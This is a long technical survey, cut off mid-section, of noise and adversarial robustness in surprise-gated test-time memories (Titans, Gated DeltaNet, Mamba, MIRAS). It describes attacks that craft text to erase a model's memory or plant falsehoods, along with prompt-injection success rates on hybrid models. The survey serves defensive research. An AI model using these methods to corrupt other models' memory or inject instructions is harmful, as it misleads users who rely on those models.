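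Real keys probably overlap more than this. SiLU lets positive numbers through and never returns anything below −0.28, so keys that pass through it lean in a shared, mostly positive direction. If their entries were random and normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1 beforehand, two unrelated keys would have an average cosine of about 0.12 instead of 0. Training may counteract this by spreading the keys apart. Di Nepi and colleagues found that their rebuilt Titans learned little at test time when they froze everything except the memory. They list interference among several possible reasons but didn't isolate its effect.

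Momentum strengthens and prolongs noisy writes too. Yuan and colleagues prove that for small steps and moderate momentum, a learner with step size θ and momentum η behaves almost exactly like one with step size θ/(1 − η) and no momentum. Their result covers squared-error losses, so it applies to this simple memory. With θ = 0.05 and no momentum, 36% of the fact survives 20 noisy tokens on its key. With η = 0.5, the effective step size is 0.1, which predicts that 12% survives. Computing the updates one by one gives 10%. At η = 0.9, the memory has applied only about half of a noisy write's eventual effect after seven tokens, so it keeps getting worse during harmless text that follows the noise.

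Repetition within a chunk can do more than erase. Because Titans adds up gradients that it computed from the weights at the chunk's start, b tokens that share a key change the output for that key to

(1 − bθ) × old output + bθ × average of the new values

This is one write with a step of bθ. *On State Reduction in Linear Attention* (2026) notes that standard DeltaNet keeps its step between 0 and 1, which keeps the memory stable, but the sum over a chunk can far exceed 1. With θ = 0.1 and 16 repeats, the step is 1.6 and the memory returns −0.6 times the old fact, plus the new material. Above a step of 2, the error grows with every chunk. With 30 repeats per chunk, it would be 32 times as large after five chunks if the gates didn't limit it.

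Whether the memory can overshoot depends on the design. Gated DeltaNet's chunked calculation is exact, so it doesn't overshoot. Averaging the gradients, as Tandon and colleagues do, also avoids overshoot, and *Modular TTT* (Tang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) offers averaging as an option. *Fast-weight Product Key Memory* (2026) divides the update to each memory slot by the number of times the chunk used that slot. *Test-Time Training Done Right* (2025) reports that accumulated updates can make fast weights explode in size or lose what they held, and rescales the weights after each update.

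### Does damage to the memory damage the model?

A model may not depend on what its memory returns as much as the word "memory" suggests. Liu, Elflein and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Training with KV Binding Is Secretly Linear Attention*, gave trained models extra inner-loop steps. The models then matched keys to values more closely but did worse at their tasks. In another experiment, the researchers retrained the models with the sign of every inner-loop update reversed, which moved the memory away from the correct values. The language model's perplexity improved slightly, from 16.43 to 16.19.

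Some researchers conclude that test-time learning layers mix information from the text in a learned way instead of storing values and looking them up. If so, corrupting a value doesn't necessarily mean that the model loses a fact.

The experiment is weaker evidence about delta-rule memories. Its language model used a loss without an error term, where reversing the sign of the update only negates each stored value, which the retrained slow weights can undo. In a delta-rule memory, the reversed update would multiply the old output by 1 + θ at every write, so repeated keys would make the output grow without limit. The erasure formula should still describe the state of a delta-rule memory, but experiments are needed to measure how much the erasure hurts the model's answers.

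### Who supplies the noise

A model reads text from its user, from web pages and documents that other people wrote, and from the output of tools it runs. If the memory lasts for only one text, users who feed it noise mostly hurt themselves. Web page authors are a greater worry, because they may want to mislead the model and the user may never see the page. Tools are probably the main source of accidental noise, such as log files, encoded images and long tables of identifiers. A tool that fetches outside content also passes on whatever strangers have put there.

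The simplest harmful input is a random string. Training can plausibly teach a model to use a small step size on random strings, since they look unlike prose and overwriting useful facts makes later predictions worse. Sun and colleagues found that letting the step size depend on the token improved a small model's perplexity from 12.35 to 11.99. This shows that the outer loop learns to vary the step size usefully, but it doesn't show that the outer loop learns to reduce it on noise.

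Current training may not teach models well to keep noise out of memory. Behrouz and colleagues trained Titans on FineWeb-Edu, a collection of web pages selected for educational value, which presumably contains little gibberish. They also trained on sequences of 4,000 tokens, which are too short to penalise the model for storing noise that erases something it needs 100,000 tokens later.

Text crafted to move the gates is harder to defend against. Anyone with a copy of the model can calculate the step size, momentum and forget gate for any text. An attacker could look for text that gets an unusually large step size, or that pushes the forget gate towards 1, where the memory loses its old content. Such text doesn't have to look random. Ordinary training gives little protection, because the attacker searches for mistakes in the gates after training has ended. Retraining on known attacks would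 change the gates, but the attacker could then search again.

Writing a plausible falsehood into the memory requires no knowledge of the model. Suppose the memory holds the date of a meeting and a web page gives a different one. The error is large because the new date contradicts the old, but a genuine change of date would produce the same key, the same kind of value and the same error. Training should teach the model to accept such updates, since later corrections in ordinary text are usually right. With θ = 0.1, the false date makes up more than half of what the memory returns after seven repetitions.

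The memory can learn a falsehood perfectly, and the surprise disappears as it does, so a falsehood isn't noise in the statistical sense. A defence that only filters out unlearnable input would let falsehoods through.

### Two differences from exploration

A surprise-gated memory lacks the self-reinforcing part of the noisy-TV problem. The agent in the maze could walk back to the television, but a memory has no policy for choosing its input. A noisy write therefore doesn't make the next token any noisier, and the amount of noise in the text limits the damage.

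A feedback loop can arise if the model is part of an agent that chooses what to read. The agent might open another page because the last one was confusing, and a memory full of noise could make more pages confusing. An agent that deliberately looked for surprising pages would have the original noisy-TV problem, with unpredictable web pages in place of the television.

The model of Tandon and colleagues trains on its own output once the tokens it has written fill a batch. If it samples each token from its own predicted probabilities, the expected gradient is zero, because on average the output matches the predictions. The weights still drift, but in no particular direction. If it always picks the most likely token, as many systems do, every batch makes it more confident in what it already writes. This training could then strengthen an error introduced by noise, even without further noise.

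The other difference is that random input can be worth remembering for a language model. A world model gains nothing by remembering which channel the television showed, because that doesn't help it predict the next one. But a user may give a language model a password at the start of a session and ask for it an hour later. A good password is random, so eight lowercase letters carry about 38 bits of surprisal when they first appear, however much the model has already read. A model that stored them can predict every letter when the password comes up again.

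Feng and colleagues base their theoretical analysis on a text in which an arbitrary pair of tokens appears once, the first token turns up again later, and the model has to supply the second. Booking references, phone numbers and variable names in a program all work this way. A memory is most useful for these items because the slow weights can already supply whatever is predictable.

The letters in a password and a corrupted file can be statistically identical. They differ in the surrounding text and in whether anyone will need them again. A filter that rejects everything unpredictable would therefore keep the password out of the memory along with the corrupted file.

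## What experiments show about noise and surprise-gated memory

No published experiment seems to test these predictions directly by feeding random or hostile text to Titans or a delta-rule memory and measuring what the memory loses. Di Nepi and colleagues tested their reimplementation of Titans on filling in missing words, forecasting and recommendation. Adding the memory consistently improved results over attention alone, but none of these tasks measures resistance to noise. *Gated Differentiable Working Memory for Long-Context Language Modeling* (2026) argues on theoretical grounds that a memory favouring high-surprisal text would waste updates on random names and numbers.

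The nearest evidence comes from experiments that researchers designed for other purposes, above all needle tests.

### Repeated filler, essays and random identifiers

A needle test hides one fact in a long text and asks for it at the end. RULER, a common set of such tests, includes these versions:

- a number hidden among a few sentences that repeat over and over
- a number hidden in essays
- a long random identifier hidden in essays

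The needle is always random, and a memory has to store it to pass. Tests with repeated filler and tests with essays differ mainly in the text around the needle. When the filler repeats, a delta-rule memory should soon almost stop writing, because its error on those sentences falls towards zero. Essays keep introducing new material, so the memory should keep writing and gradually overwrite the needle.

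*Gated Delta Networks* (Yang, Kautz and Hatamizadeh, 2024) introduced Gated DeltaNet and reported these tests. *Gated DeltaNet-2* (2026) repeated them with newly trained models. The table gives results for 1.3-billion-parameter models on texts of about 4,000 tokens. It includes Mamba-2 for comparison because Mamba-2's memory has a forget gate but doesn't scale its writes by the prediction error.

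| Model | Repeated filler | Essays | Random identifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeltaNet (2024) | 99.0% | 18.6% | 22.4% |
| Gated DeltaNet (2024) | 91.4% | 92.2% | 27.6% |
| Gated DeltaNet (retrained, 2026) | 100.0% | 87.2% | 60.6% |
| Mamba-2 (2024) | 65.4% | 56.2% | 4.6% |

DeltaNet's results closely fit the prediction. It found almost every needle in repeated filler but fewer than one in five in essays. Yang and colleagues explain that DeltaNet changes only one key-value pair at a time, so it cannot quickly clear irrelevant content. Gated DeltaNet can do so with its forget gate, which greatly improved retrieval from essays at this length.

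At 8,000 tokens, the forget gate was no longer enough. The 2024 Gated DeltaNet still found 91.8% of needles in repeated filler, but only 29.6% in essays. The retrained version scored 97.6% and 32.0%. It was trained on 4,000-token sequences, so some of the failure may come from the unfamiliar length. But length can't be the whole explanation, because the same model did well with repeated filler at the same length.

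*Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention* (Lindqvist and Orvieto, 2026) reports a controlled comparison of several kinds of memory, each trained inside the same model design with about 340 million parameters. They included gated linear attention, which has a forget gate but no error term, and Kimi Delta Attention, the refined Gated DeltaNet used in Kimi Linear. The table shows results at 8,000 tokens, with ranges covering three ways of prompting for the answer.

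| Memory | Error term? | Repeated filler | Essays |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeltaNet | Yes | 97–99% | 16–28% |
| Gated DeltaNet | Yes | 99–100% | 10–17% |
| Kimi Delta Attention | Yes | 87–91% | 11–32% |
| Gated linear attention | No | 0–9% | 10–23% |

With repeated filler, only the memories with an error term kept the needle. Lindqvist and Orvieto attribute this to the delta rule, which overwrites what it stored under a repeated key instead of adding to it. With essays, the error term gave no clear advantage. Results with essays were similar at 4,000 tokens, where gated linear attention scored 30–71%, DeltaNet 24–72% and Gated DeltaNet 48–72%, although Kimi Delta Attention did better at 55–97%.

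This is good evidence for half of the noisy-TV argument. Writing in proportion to the error protects a memory from text it can learn to predict, but much less from text it keeps failing to predict. But essays aren't noise, so a haystack of random characters would be a more direct test, and it would be easy to add to the existing ones. The memory could do worse with random characters than with essays, or better if the learned gates detect gibberish and block it.

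Very small models don't follow the pattern. *Dual DeltaNet* (2026) reports that a Gated DeltaNet-2 model with 130 million parameters, tested at 4,000 tokens, found 14.2% of needles in repeated filler and 28.4% in essays. Perhaps such a small model, trained on only about 5 billion tokens, hadn't learned to give repeated sentences the same keys.

### Low scores don't always mean erasure

A model can fail a needle test even though its memory still holds part of the needle. Lindqvist and Orvieto also tested the models by giving them each correct piece of the answer before asking for the next. With essays at 8,000 tokens, DeltaNet and Kimi Delta Attention then got 78% of the pieces right, and Gated DeltaNet got 48%. Much of the information had evidently survived, but not reliably enough for the models to produce the whole number.

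Training also makes a large difference. Lindqvist and Orvieto trained another Kimi Delta Attention model with the same architecture and the same amount of text, but with two changes. They repeated some sentences later in the same text, and they gave extra weight to tokens that were much easier to predict with a longer context. At 8,000 tokens, its score with essays was 90–97%, compared with 11–32% after ordinary training. (It was less consistent at 4,000 tokens, where one prompt gave only 40%.)

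Ordinary text seems to give a model little practice at recall. In a sample of the web text used for training, only 1.7% of tokens completed a rare pair of tokens that had already appeared in the same context. When Lindqvist and Orvieto trained a single DeltaNet layer purely on recall, it learned to retrieve 3,442 of 4,096 random pairs from a 16,000-token text. So the low scores with essays don't reflect a fixed limit of delta-rule memories. Better training might also reduce the damage from noise, but nobody has shown that it would, and the improved model still returned at most 7% of random identifiers at 8,000 tokens.

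Low identifier scores don't show that the memory rejects random content, because identifiers are longer than numbers as well as more random. A model with a 97% chance of getting each token right will produce a whole 30-token identifier only 40% of the time. Kimi Delta Attention's results at 2,000 tokens are similar. It got 97% of tokens right when given the preceding ones, and 38% of whole identifiers right with the same prompt.

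Attention doesn't necessarily make up for a weak memory either. *Gated DeltaNet-2* tested a hybrid of Gated DeltaNet and attention over a 2,000-token window. With repeated filler, the hybrid scored 47.2% at 4,000 tokens and 22.4% at 8,000, far below the version without attention. The window covers half of the shorter text and a quarter of the longer one, so the hybrid probably found few needles outside it. It seems to have learned to rely on attention for recall, so a model with attention may never learn to use its memory well. The Qwen models' attention layers can select from the whole text, so they won't necessarily fail in the same way.

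### How much the error term contributes

The needle comparisons depend on the assumption that prediction error drives the writes. In *Error Correction in Trained TTT Layers*, Hu (2026) tested this assumption in TTT-Linear, the single-matrix memory that Sun and colleagues introduced in 2024. In two trained models, with 760 million and 1.3 billion parameters, Hu removed the part of each update that comes from the memory's own prediction. Hu then rescaled the remaining part, which comes from the target value, to keep each token's write at its original size.

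On about 100,000 tokens of *War and Peace*, writing to memory without subtracting what it already predicted raised perplexity by only 2.8–2.9%. Stopping all writes raised it by a factor of 4.2–4.5. The models therefore depended heavily on writing to memory, but hardly at all on the subtraction.

The writes could still depend on the error. TTT-Linear normalises its prediction before comparing it with the target, and the remaining part of the update still depends on that prediction. That part can shrink when the prediction and the target point in the same direction. The test also reset the memory every 2,048 tokens and didn't measure whether the models could recall or revise particular facts.

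*Gated DeltaNet-2* includes a cleaner comparison for the delta rule. A retrained model with the same memory size and number of parameters as the full model added new content without first subtracting the old prediction. Its perplexity on Wikipedia text was only about 2% higher than the full model's (16.28 versus 15.90), but its needle scores were 7.6 points lower with essays at 4,000 tokens, 17.7 points lower with random identifiers at 2,000 tokens, and 6.9 points lower with several needles in the text.

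So the error term matters much more for recall than for perplexity. A memory without it would avoid oversized writes on surprising tokens, but it would recall less from ordinary text. A noise test that measured only perplexity could also miss most of the damage.

### SR-TTT and early needles

SR-TTT gates memory by surprise more explicitly. Besides its fast weights, the model has a cache that keeps exact copies of tokens whose associative loss is above the 95th percentile of recent text. The cache was meant to keep later updates from overwriting a surprising needle.

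The first version of the work reported that the cache improved exact recall by 20 to 23 percentage points in texts of 2,048 tokens. *SR-TTT Does Not Learn Retrieval* (Swamynathan, 2026) retracted those gains. The scoring code was off by one position, so the model read each answer token before predicting it. The cache also gave the model access to later parts of the text. Under the faulty scoring, a model reached 100% accuracy on texts that didn't contain the answer.

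In the corrected experiment, Swamynathan hid an eight-digit pass key in simple children's stories and tested one model without the cache and two with it, each on the same 750 texts. No model produced the full key in any of the 2,250 trials.

The storage figures are more informative than the zeros because they measure the surprise filter by itself. At the time of the question, the cache held 0–1% of the key's digits when the key appeared a tenth of the way into the text, and 49–66% when it appeared in the middle of a text of 2,048 or 4,096 tokens.

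Swamynathan calls the cause *burn-in*. At the start of a text, the fast weights haven't adapted yet, so every token has a large error and the key doesn't stand out. After they have adapted to the story, ordinary sentences produce smaller errors and the key is more likely to exceed the threshold.

Noise could hide a fact in the same way. A long stretch of random characters would raise the filter's threshold, so a phone number just after it might not be surprising enough to store. The experiment didn't test this, but it follows from how a percentile threshold works.

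Swamynathan suspects that Titans has a similar bias against early facts and suggests measuring it. The bias may well take a different form in Titans because it has no threshold, so a fact near the beginning, where errors are large, should get a large write. But the tokens around it would also get large writes, which could interfere with the fact.

SR-TTT also had trouble retrieving what was stored. When Swamynathan forced the entire key into the cache, neither of the two models returned it in any of 450 trials each. At 2,048 tokens, they got 16–17% of the digits right, compared with 10% for guessing. The cache looked up entries by their content and didn't record their order. Eight digits from one sentence have very similar content, so the model had little basis for ordering them. Extra training raised the attention on the correct digit from 6% to 15%, but accuracy didn't measurably improve.

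Because of this addressing failure, the zero scores can't show how much harm the surprise filter did. The model also had only 15.8 million parameters, and the results come from a single training run with one kind of needle and no attacker. Still, this is one of the few direct measurements of what a surprise filter stores, and the filter missed early facts even in clean text.

### Titans in a world model, and surprise in a robot

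*On Memory* (Laird and Clark, 2025) compared Titans with other kinds of memory outside language, in a world model that predicts views of a two-room maze with random wall colours and objects. The model first watched a sequence, then received only the opening frames and had to reproduce the rest from memory. Laird and Clark tested four kinds of memory, each connected to the model in five ways.

Over ten steps, the models with Titans memory did worse than the model with no added memory in 11 of 15 comparisons of image quality. Their error in the model's internal features was lower in four of five cases, which Laird and Clark took as a sign that the features had partly collapsed. The best results came from mLSTM, a matrix memory that gradually fades old content and has no error term. On a similarity scale where 1 means identical images, mLSTM reached 0.78, the best Titans version 0.71 and the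 model without added memory 0.70.

Laird and Clark suggest that early but surprising memories can overpower recent ones, which matter more for predicting the next frame. If so, relying on surprise favored less useful memories even in an environment without noise. This seems the opposite of SR-TTT's trouble with early needles, but both could come from the large errors at the start of a sequence. A percentile filter adjusts its threshold to these errors, while Titans turns them into large writes.

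The comparison is too weak to settle the matter. Each result averages three training runs, and many of the differences between Titans and the basic model are smaller than the reported standard errors. Laird and Clark also mention that shortcuts in training may have put Titans at a disadvantage. Perhaps more importantly, the Titans update they describe has no momentum and no factor that shrinks old content, so early writes would linger whether or not the input was surprising.

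Surprise did better as a storage rule for a robot. In *Worth Remembering*, Gorlo, Wise and colleagues (2026) stored short video clips from surprising moments in a robot's memory system and asked questions about seven long outdoor recordings. For comparison, they stored the same number of clips chosen at random or at regular intervals.

| What the system stored | Correct answers | Average error about when something happened |
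|---|---|---|
| No clips | 71.1% | 1.79 minutes |
| Clips at regular intervals | 76.1% | 1.94 minutes |
| Clips at random moments | 76.1% | 1.97 minutes |
| Clips from surprising moments | 79.6% | 1.51 minutes |

The questions didn't specifically ask about surprising events. Gorlo and colleagues think surprise helped because people tend to refer to unusual things when they ask about the past. Storing more clips wasn't enough by itself, since answers about timing were slightly worse with the random or regular clips than with no clips.

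The method already has some protection against noise because it measures surprise in features from a video model that should ignore unpredictable details such as rustling leaves. Pathak and colleagues avoided predicting pixels for the same reason. The experiment therefore supports using surprise to decide what to store once most of the noise has been removed. It didn't test noisy features or deliberate attempts to fill the robot's memory with useless data.

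### Learning among random rewards

An older paper, *Explain My Surprise* (Sorokin, Buzun and colleagues, 2022), did add noise on purpose. It introduced MemUP, a method for training a memory to connect events that are far apart. MemUP picks the moments that are hardest to predict from nearby information and trains the memory to help predict them. Surprise determines what the memory trains on, but not how strongly it writes each input.

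Sorokin and colleagues recognised that this made MemUP vulnerable to the noisy-TV problem. They tested this in a long corridor with a hint at the start. At one later decision point, the reward depended on the agent's action and the hint. At up to 19 other points, the reward was +4 or −3 at random, so no memory could help predict it. MemUP's uncertainty estimates were high for both kinds of event.

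The test varied the number of random events and the number of events selected for each training update, covering 25 combinations. Learning slowed as the number of random events increased. With 19 random events and one selected per update, no run solved the task within 45,000 updates. Selecting two or three events let most runs succeed but required more computation per update.

If the method chose evenly among the 20 events, it would pick the useful one only 5% of the time. Most of the training was therefore on noise, as expected from the noisy-TV argument. But the damage was gradual, and Sorokin and colleagues conclude that the memory could still learn fairly quickly when 80% of the selected events were noise.

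That tolerance probably won't carry over to a test-time memory. MemUP trained over thousands of updates, so the effects of random rewards could average out while the useful event kept pushing the memory in the same direction. A test-time memory may receive a fact only once, with no later chance to relearn it if noise overwrites it. MemUP's result is more encouraging for the outer loop, which might learn good gates from noisy data if the training text includes enough cases where good gates matter.

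### Short texts that erase a memory

None of the experiments so far has involved an attacker. The closest test with one uses Mamba, a language model that replaces attention with a fixed-size state. *Hidden State Poisoning Attacks against Mamba-based Language Models* (Le Mercier, Develder and Demeester, 2026) tested whether a short piece of text can make such a model lose what it read earlier.

Each test began with the summary of a scientific paper, followed by a short hostile text, six unrelated summaries, and true-or-false questions about the first summary. The score ran from 0 for guessing to 1 for perfect answers. The researchers tried seven hostile texts, each on 120 random selections of summaries.

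Mamba's average score fell by 62%, from 0.242 to about 0.09. Five of the seven texts caused a statistically clear drop in accuracy, of 5.0 to 8.1 percentage points. The drops don't seem to come only from instructions to forget. In a wider set of tests, one text that didn't ask the model to forget lowered accuracy by 5.4 points, compared with 7.5 for a nearly identical text that did mention forgetting.

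The comparison with Transformers is suggestive but imperfect. Without an attack, Mamba answered only 61.5% of questions correctly, where guessing gives 50%. Pythia, a Transformer of the same size with the same training data, scored close to 50% throughout, so attacks could hardly lower its score. SmolLM3, a more capable Transformer, scored 100% without an attack and never fell below 98.3%. But SmolLM3 had also been trained to follow instructions, and Le Mercier and colleagues knew of no comparable open Mamba model.

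Results for hybrids were mixed. Jamba, a 52-billion-parameter model whose architecture is seven-eighths Mamba blocks, scored at least 0.992 with all seven texts. One input found by computer search reduced its score to zero, while three instruction-trained Transformers withstood the same input. That input also reduced the score of Pythia, a pure Transformer, to zero, so Jamba's collapse isn't clear evidence of a weakness in its Mamba layers.

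Prompt injection, an attack in which text is planted to make a model follow someone else's instructions, gives better evidence about hybrids. Adding text similar to the memory-erasing text changed the success rates as follows.

| Model | Plain injection | With added text |
|---|---|---|
| Jamba (hybrid) | 0.490 | 0.743 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters (Transformer) | 0.403 | 0.510 |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion parameters (Transformer) | 0.272 | 0.165 |

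Jamba had the largest increase, but the smaller Llama model also became easier to attack, so an erased state cannot explain all of the effect. Antonelli, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026) found in *Test-Time Training Undermines Safety Guardrails* that updating weights at test time can also weaken a model's safety training.

Mamba erases old content through gates that respond to the input. For each token, the model calculates how much of its old state to keep and how strongly to write the new token. If a text reduces the share it keeps to 10% per token, only one millionth of the old content remains after six tokens. In one check, a six-token text made the first layer's state almost the same whether or not an earlier passage came before it. But erasing that layer wasn't enough to ruin the answers. Most inputs that the researchers optimised to erase it did less damage than the seven ordinary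 texts, and the later drop in scores tracked activity in the middle layers much more closely.

Mamba's update contains no prediction error, so these results don't show whether surprise makes a memory easier to attack. They are more relevant to the forget gates in Titans and Gated DeltaNet, which also depend on the input. Yang and colleagues describe quick clearing of the memory as an advantage when the subject changes, but hostile text might trigger it too. The gate's design also matters. The same seven texts had mixed effects on Mamba-2, which uses a simpler gate, and bringing its score to zero took a more targeted search.

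Removing the forget gate would prevent this, but it would greatly weaken retrieval, since DeltaNet, which has no forget gate, failed to retrieve most needles hidden in essays.

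## Limiting how much one input can write

The simplest way to protect a memory is to limit how much any one token can change it. The idea comes mainly from robust statistics, which studies how to get good estimates from data with some bad values. If nine thermometers show 20 degrees and a broken one shows 1,000, the average is 118, but the median (the middle value) is still 20.

The average of a set of numbers minimizes total squared error, and the median minimizes total absolute error, which makes the average more sensitive to outliers. A delta-rule memory also reduces squared error, so it is sensitive to outliers too. The size of each write is proportional to the error and has no upper limit.

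The Huber loss, which the statistician Peter Huber proposed in 1964, uses squared error for small errors and absolute error for large ones. For an error a and a threshold δ,

H(a) = ½a² if |a| ≤ δ

H(a) = δ(|a| − ½δ) if |a| > δ

The gradient of the Huber loss equals the error *a* when |*a*| is at most the threshold δ, and stays at δ or −δ beyond it. For an error of 10 and a threshold of 1, half the squared error is 50, with a gradient of 10, while the Huber loss is 9.5, with a gradient of 1. With the same key and step size, the Huber loss therefore produces a write one-tenth the size. An error of 1,000 would produce the same write.

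### The MIRAS proposal

Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues (2025), in *It's All Connected*, proposed using the Huber loss in test-time memories. The proposal is part of MIRAS, a framework that describes a memory by its structure, its loss, its way of forgetting and its update algorithm. They found that almost all existing models use either squared error or the dot-product loss of linear attention, and they suggest three Huber-type alternatives:

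- The memory caps each number in the error vector separately.
- The memory caps the length of the whole error vector and keeps its direction.
- The memory switches from squared to absolute error when the error vector's length passes the threshold.

For a single-matrix memory with keys of length 1, the gradient is exactly as long as the error, so the second version is the same as gradient clipping, which shortens any gradient above a set length.

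The third version is the one in YAAD, a model with a two-layer memory network and a forget gate. The gradient of the absolute error in its formula is a vector of plus and minus ones, which has length 8 if the value has 64 numbers. Taken literally, the formula would make the write in a single-matrix memory jump from δ to 8δ as the error passed the threshold, and the switch would make writes smaller only for errors above 8δ. The write is still bounded, and the model can learn a lower δ to compensate.

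YAAD calculates its threshold δ from the current token, so training could teach the model to use a low δ for gibberish. But an attacker with a copy of the model could search for text that raises δ, as with the other learned gates.

The cap helped only a little on ordinary benchmarks. Without it, YAAD's average score fell from 53.98 to 53.04. With a cap that used the same threshold for every token, the score was 52.19, lower than with no cap. Removing the forget gate lowered the score the most, to 50.63.

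In a Google post, Behrouz and colleagues describe YAAD as less sensitive to outliers, "like a single typo in a large document". The experiments covered language modelling, common-sense questions and needle tests, but didn't test typos or any other corrupted input. Behrouz and colleagues call the filler in one needle test "synthetic noise", though in RULER this filler is a few repeated sentences, which a memory can learn to predict. At 8,000 tokens, YAAD retrieved 94.4% of the needles in that test, and DeltaNet, which has no cap, retrieved 98.6%.

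YAAD found 93.2% of needles in 8,000 tokens of essays, while two older models, Gated DeltaNet and DeltaNet, found 26.4% and 12.8%. The cap probably isn't the reason for the difference, because MEMORA, another MIRAS model, uses plain squared error and also scored 93.2%. YAAD and MEMORA share a two-layer memory and more detailed gates.

The third MIRAS model, MONETA, amplifies large errors instead of capping them. Its loss raises errors to a power p, and p = 3 worked best among the values tested, which ranged from 1 to 4. At p = 3, an error ten times as large produces a gradient a hundred times as large. Behrouz and colleagues attribute MONETA's high score with repeated filler partly to its loss being more robust to noise. That explanation is doubtful, since this loss is more sensitive to outliers than squared error.

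### Limits that many designs already have

A write's effect on the output for its own key grows with the square of the key's length, so a key three times as long would have nine times the effect. Titans and the MIRAS models avoid this by rescaling keys to length 1.

Zhang, Ta and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Weight Attention for Continual Learning*, adjust the step size instead. Their Falcon models divide it by the key's squared length:

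step size = β / (‖key‖² + λ + ε)

Here λ sets the strength of forgetting and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. If both are zero, the write multiplies the error on the current token by 1 − β. Zhang and colleagues keep β between 0 and 2, so this error always shrinks.

That prevents runaway updates, but it doesn't keep out noise. At β = 1, the memory stores a random value perfectly and loses whatever it held under that key. The write still grows in proportion to the error. As Zhang and colleagues point out, improving on each token doesn't guarantee that the total loss over the text will fall.

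Lai, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Linear Attention with Residual Learning*, clip each number in an error vector to between −1 and 1, which they show amounts to using a Huber loss. Their models add a second matrix that learns to correct the first one's errors, and the clipping applies only to what the second matrix stores. Removing the clipping made internal activations grow out of control during training in the linear-attention version, but made almost no difference in the delta-rule version. Lai and colleagues attribute this to the delta rule's own stability, since it subtracts what the memory already predicts. Clipping may therefore do little harm to a delta-rule memory on ordinary text, but these results don't show how much it would help with hostile text.

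Gradient clipping is also common in ordinary model training, but there it doesn't limit what the memory writes at test time. Chen, for example, clips gradients at 1.0 when training Mela, which limits how much the weights change during the outer loop.

Mela, like ATLAS, rescales each memory update with Muon, so every write is about the same size however large the errors were. This improved perplexity from 16.30 to 16.09. Mela makes one such update for each chunk of 2,048 tokens, so a thousand small errors in the same chunk can't add up to a huge write, as they could if the cap applied to each token separately.

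The drawback is that predictable text also gets a full-sized write. The learned step size can't easily shrink that write, because in Chen's equations the rescaling comes after the step size and largely cancels it. Giving noise a small step size would shift the write's direction towards the carried-over momentum but leave its size about the same.

### The forget gate as protection and exposure

The forget gate can clear out noise that has already entered the memory. Hostile text can also use it to clear out everything else.

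Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *How Can Mamba Learn In Context with Outliers and Generalize Provably?*, analyse how a gate can protect against bad input. A prompt shows a model several labelled examples and asks it to label a new one. Some examples contain an outlier pattern, and their labels are random. In a one-layer Mamba, a single gate value g, between 0 and 1, sets both how strongly an example enters the memory and how much older content stays. Example number i ends up with the weight

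g_i × (1 − g_{i+1}) × (1 − g_{i+2}) × …

with one factor for each later item in the prompt. Li and colleagues prove that training on such prompts pushes g towards zero for corrupted examples, which then add almost nothing and displace almost nothing. The model can still label correctly when nearly all the examples are corrupted. A linear Transformer, which is the same model without the gate, has a guarantee only if fewer than half are.

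The proof assumes that new outliers are combinations of patterns that appeared in training, so it doesn't cover an attacker who finds a new kind of outlier. It also assumes that a prompt contains fewer corrupted examples than a typical training prompt did. If a typical training prompt had 20 examples and half were corrupted, the guarantee covers fewer than ten corrupted examples, even in a prompt of 100. For a model trained on short texts, the proof would therefore give little assurance about very long ones.

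By the same formula, one later token with g = 0.99 leaves only 1% of everything before it. Le Mercier and colleagues found that Mamba didn't lose everything in their attacks. When they added a reminder, just before the questions, to focus on the original summary, Mamba's average score under attack rose from 0.09 to about 0.17. They also tested the reminder with Nemotron-3-Nano, a hybrid of Mamba-2 and attention. One of the seven hostile texts lowered its score from 0.892 to 0.683, while the other six raised it slightly.

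Titans and Gated DeltaNet have separate gates for writing and forgetting. A token could therefore erase the memory without causing a large write, and a cap on writes would not prevent this.

A designer could also limit the forget gate. If the memory always kept at least 99% of its content at each token, six hostile tokens could remove at most 6%. But when the subject changed, the model would need about 230 tokens to reduce old content to a tenth, and a hostile text of that length could erase just as much.

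### Many small writes

Capping each write helps much less when noise arrives in small amounts. The table shows this for a single-matrix memory with a step size of 0.1, a Huber threshold of 1, and no momentum or forgetting. The memory starts with the correct value, 0.5, and then receives other values under the same key.

| What arrives | Output with squared error | Output with the Huber loss |
|---|---|---|
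| 10.5, once | 1.5 | 0.6 |
| 10.5, seven times | 5.7 | 1.2 |
| −0.5, seven times | −0.02 | −0.02 |
| 0.5 or −0.5 at random, twenty times | 0.06 on average | 0.06 on average |

The cap works well against the single extreme value. It also slows down a repeated one, since moving the output halfway to 10.5 takes 50 repetitions instead of seven. But a web page can easily repeat something 50 times. The cap has no effect in the last two rows because no error exceeds 1.

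If the noise is larger, the cap delays the damage. Suppose the memory holds 1 and receives 1 or −1 at random. After 20 tokens, the memory retains an average of 36% of the fact with the cap and 12% without it. After 45 tokens, the capped memory retains 10%.

Lowering the threshold would catch smaller errors, but it would also weaken the memory's ability to learn. With a threshold of 0.1, a new fact with an error of 1 would be stored at 1% strength the first time it appeared, instead of 10%.

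Behrouz and colleagues also propose a forgetting rule that zeroes any weight already very close to zero. This could delete small writes to unused parts of the memory before they build up. But the rule also moves all other weights towards zero by a fixed amount at every step. If that amount were 0.01, a weight of 0.5 would reach zero in 50 tokens unless new writes renewed it.

### Why a cap can't recognise a true surprise

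Curiosity researchers also rescale the surprise signal. Burda's group divided curiosity rewards by a running estimate of their spread to keep them on a similar scale across games. This doesn't solve the noisy-TV problem, because it leaves the order of the rewards unchanged. If the television gives a reward of 3 and an unexplored room gives 1, the television is still more attractive after both are divided by 3.

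Limiting the size of a write helps a memory more than it helps a curious agent, because a memory can't control its input, so the size of a write matters more than its rank. But dividing by the recent average error could let a stretch of noise hide an important fact that comes just after it. SR-TTT's percentile threshold could have the same problem.

The bigger problem is that the size of an error doesn't show whether the input is true or useful, so a cap weakens a real change to a meeting's date as much as a false one.

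Robust statistics can limit the influence of outliers because it usually has many measurements of the same thing, most of them good. If one of ten thermometers is broken, the other nine still give a good estimate. But a password may appear only once in a long text about something else, which makes it the outlier. To treat the password differently from a corrupted file, the memory needs other information, such as how unpredictable similar input has been so far.

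## Estimating how much of the surprise is noise

A memory could compare each of its errors with the expected error. A 3-degree error from a thermometer is no reason to revise anything if the thermometer is usually off by that much, but it matters if the usual error is 0.1 degrees. Curiosity researchers have built several versions of this comparison, and similar ideas have recently appeared in language-model layers.

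### Subtracting the expected error

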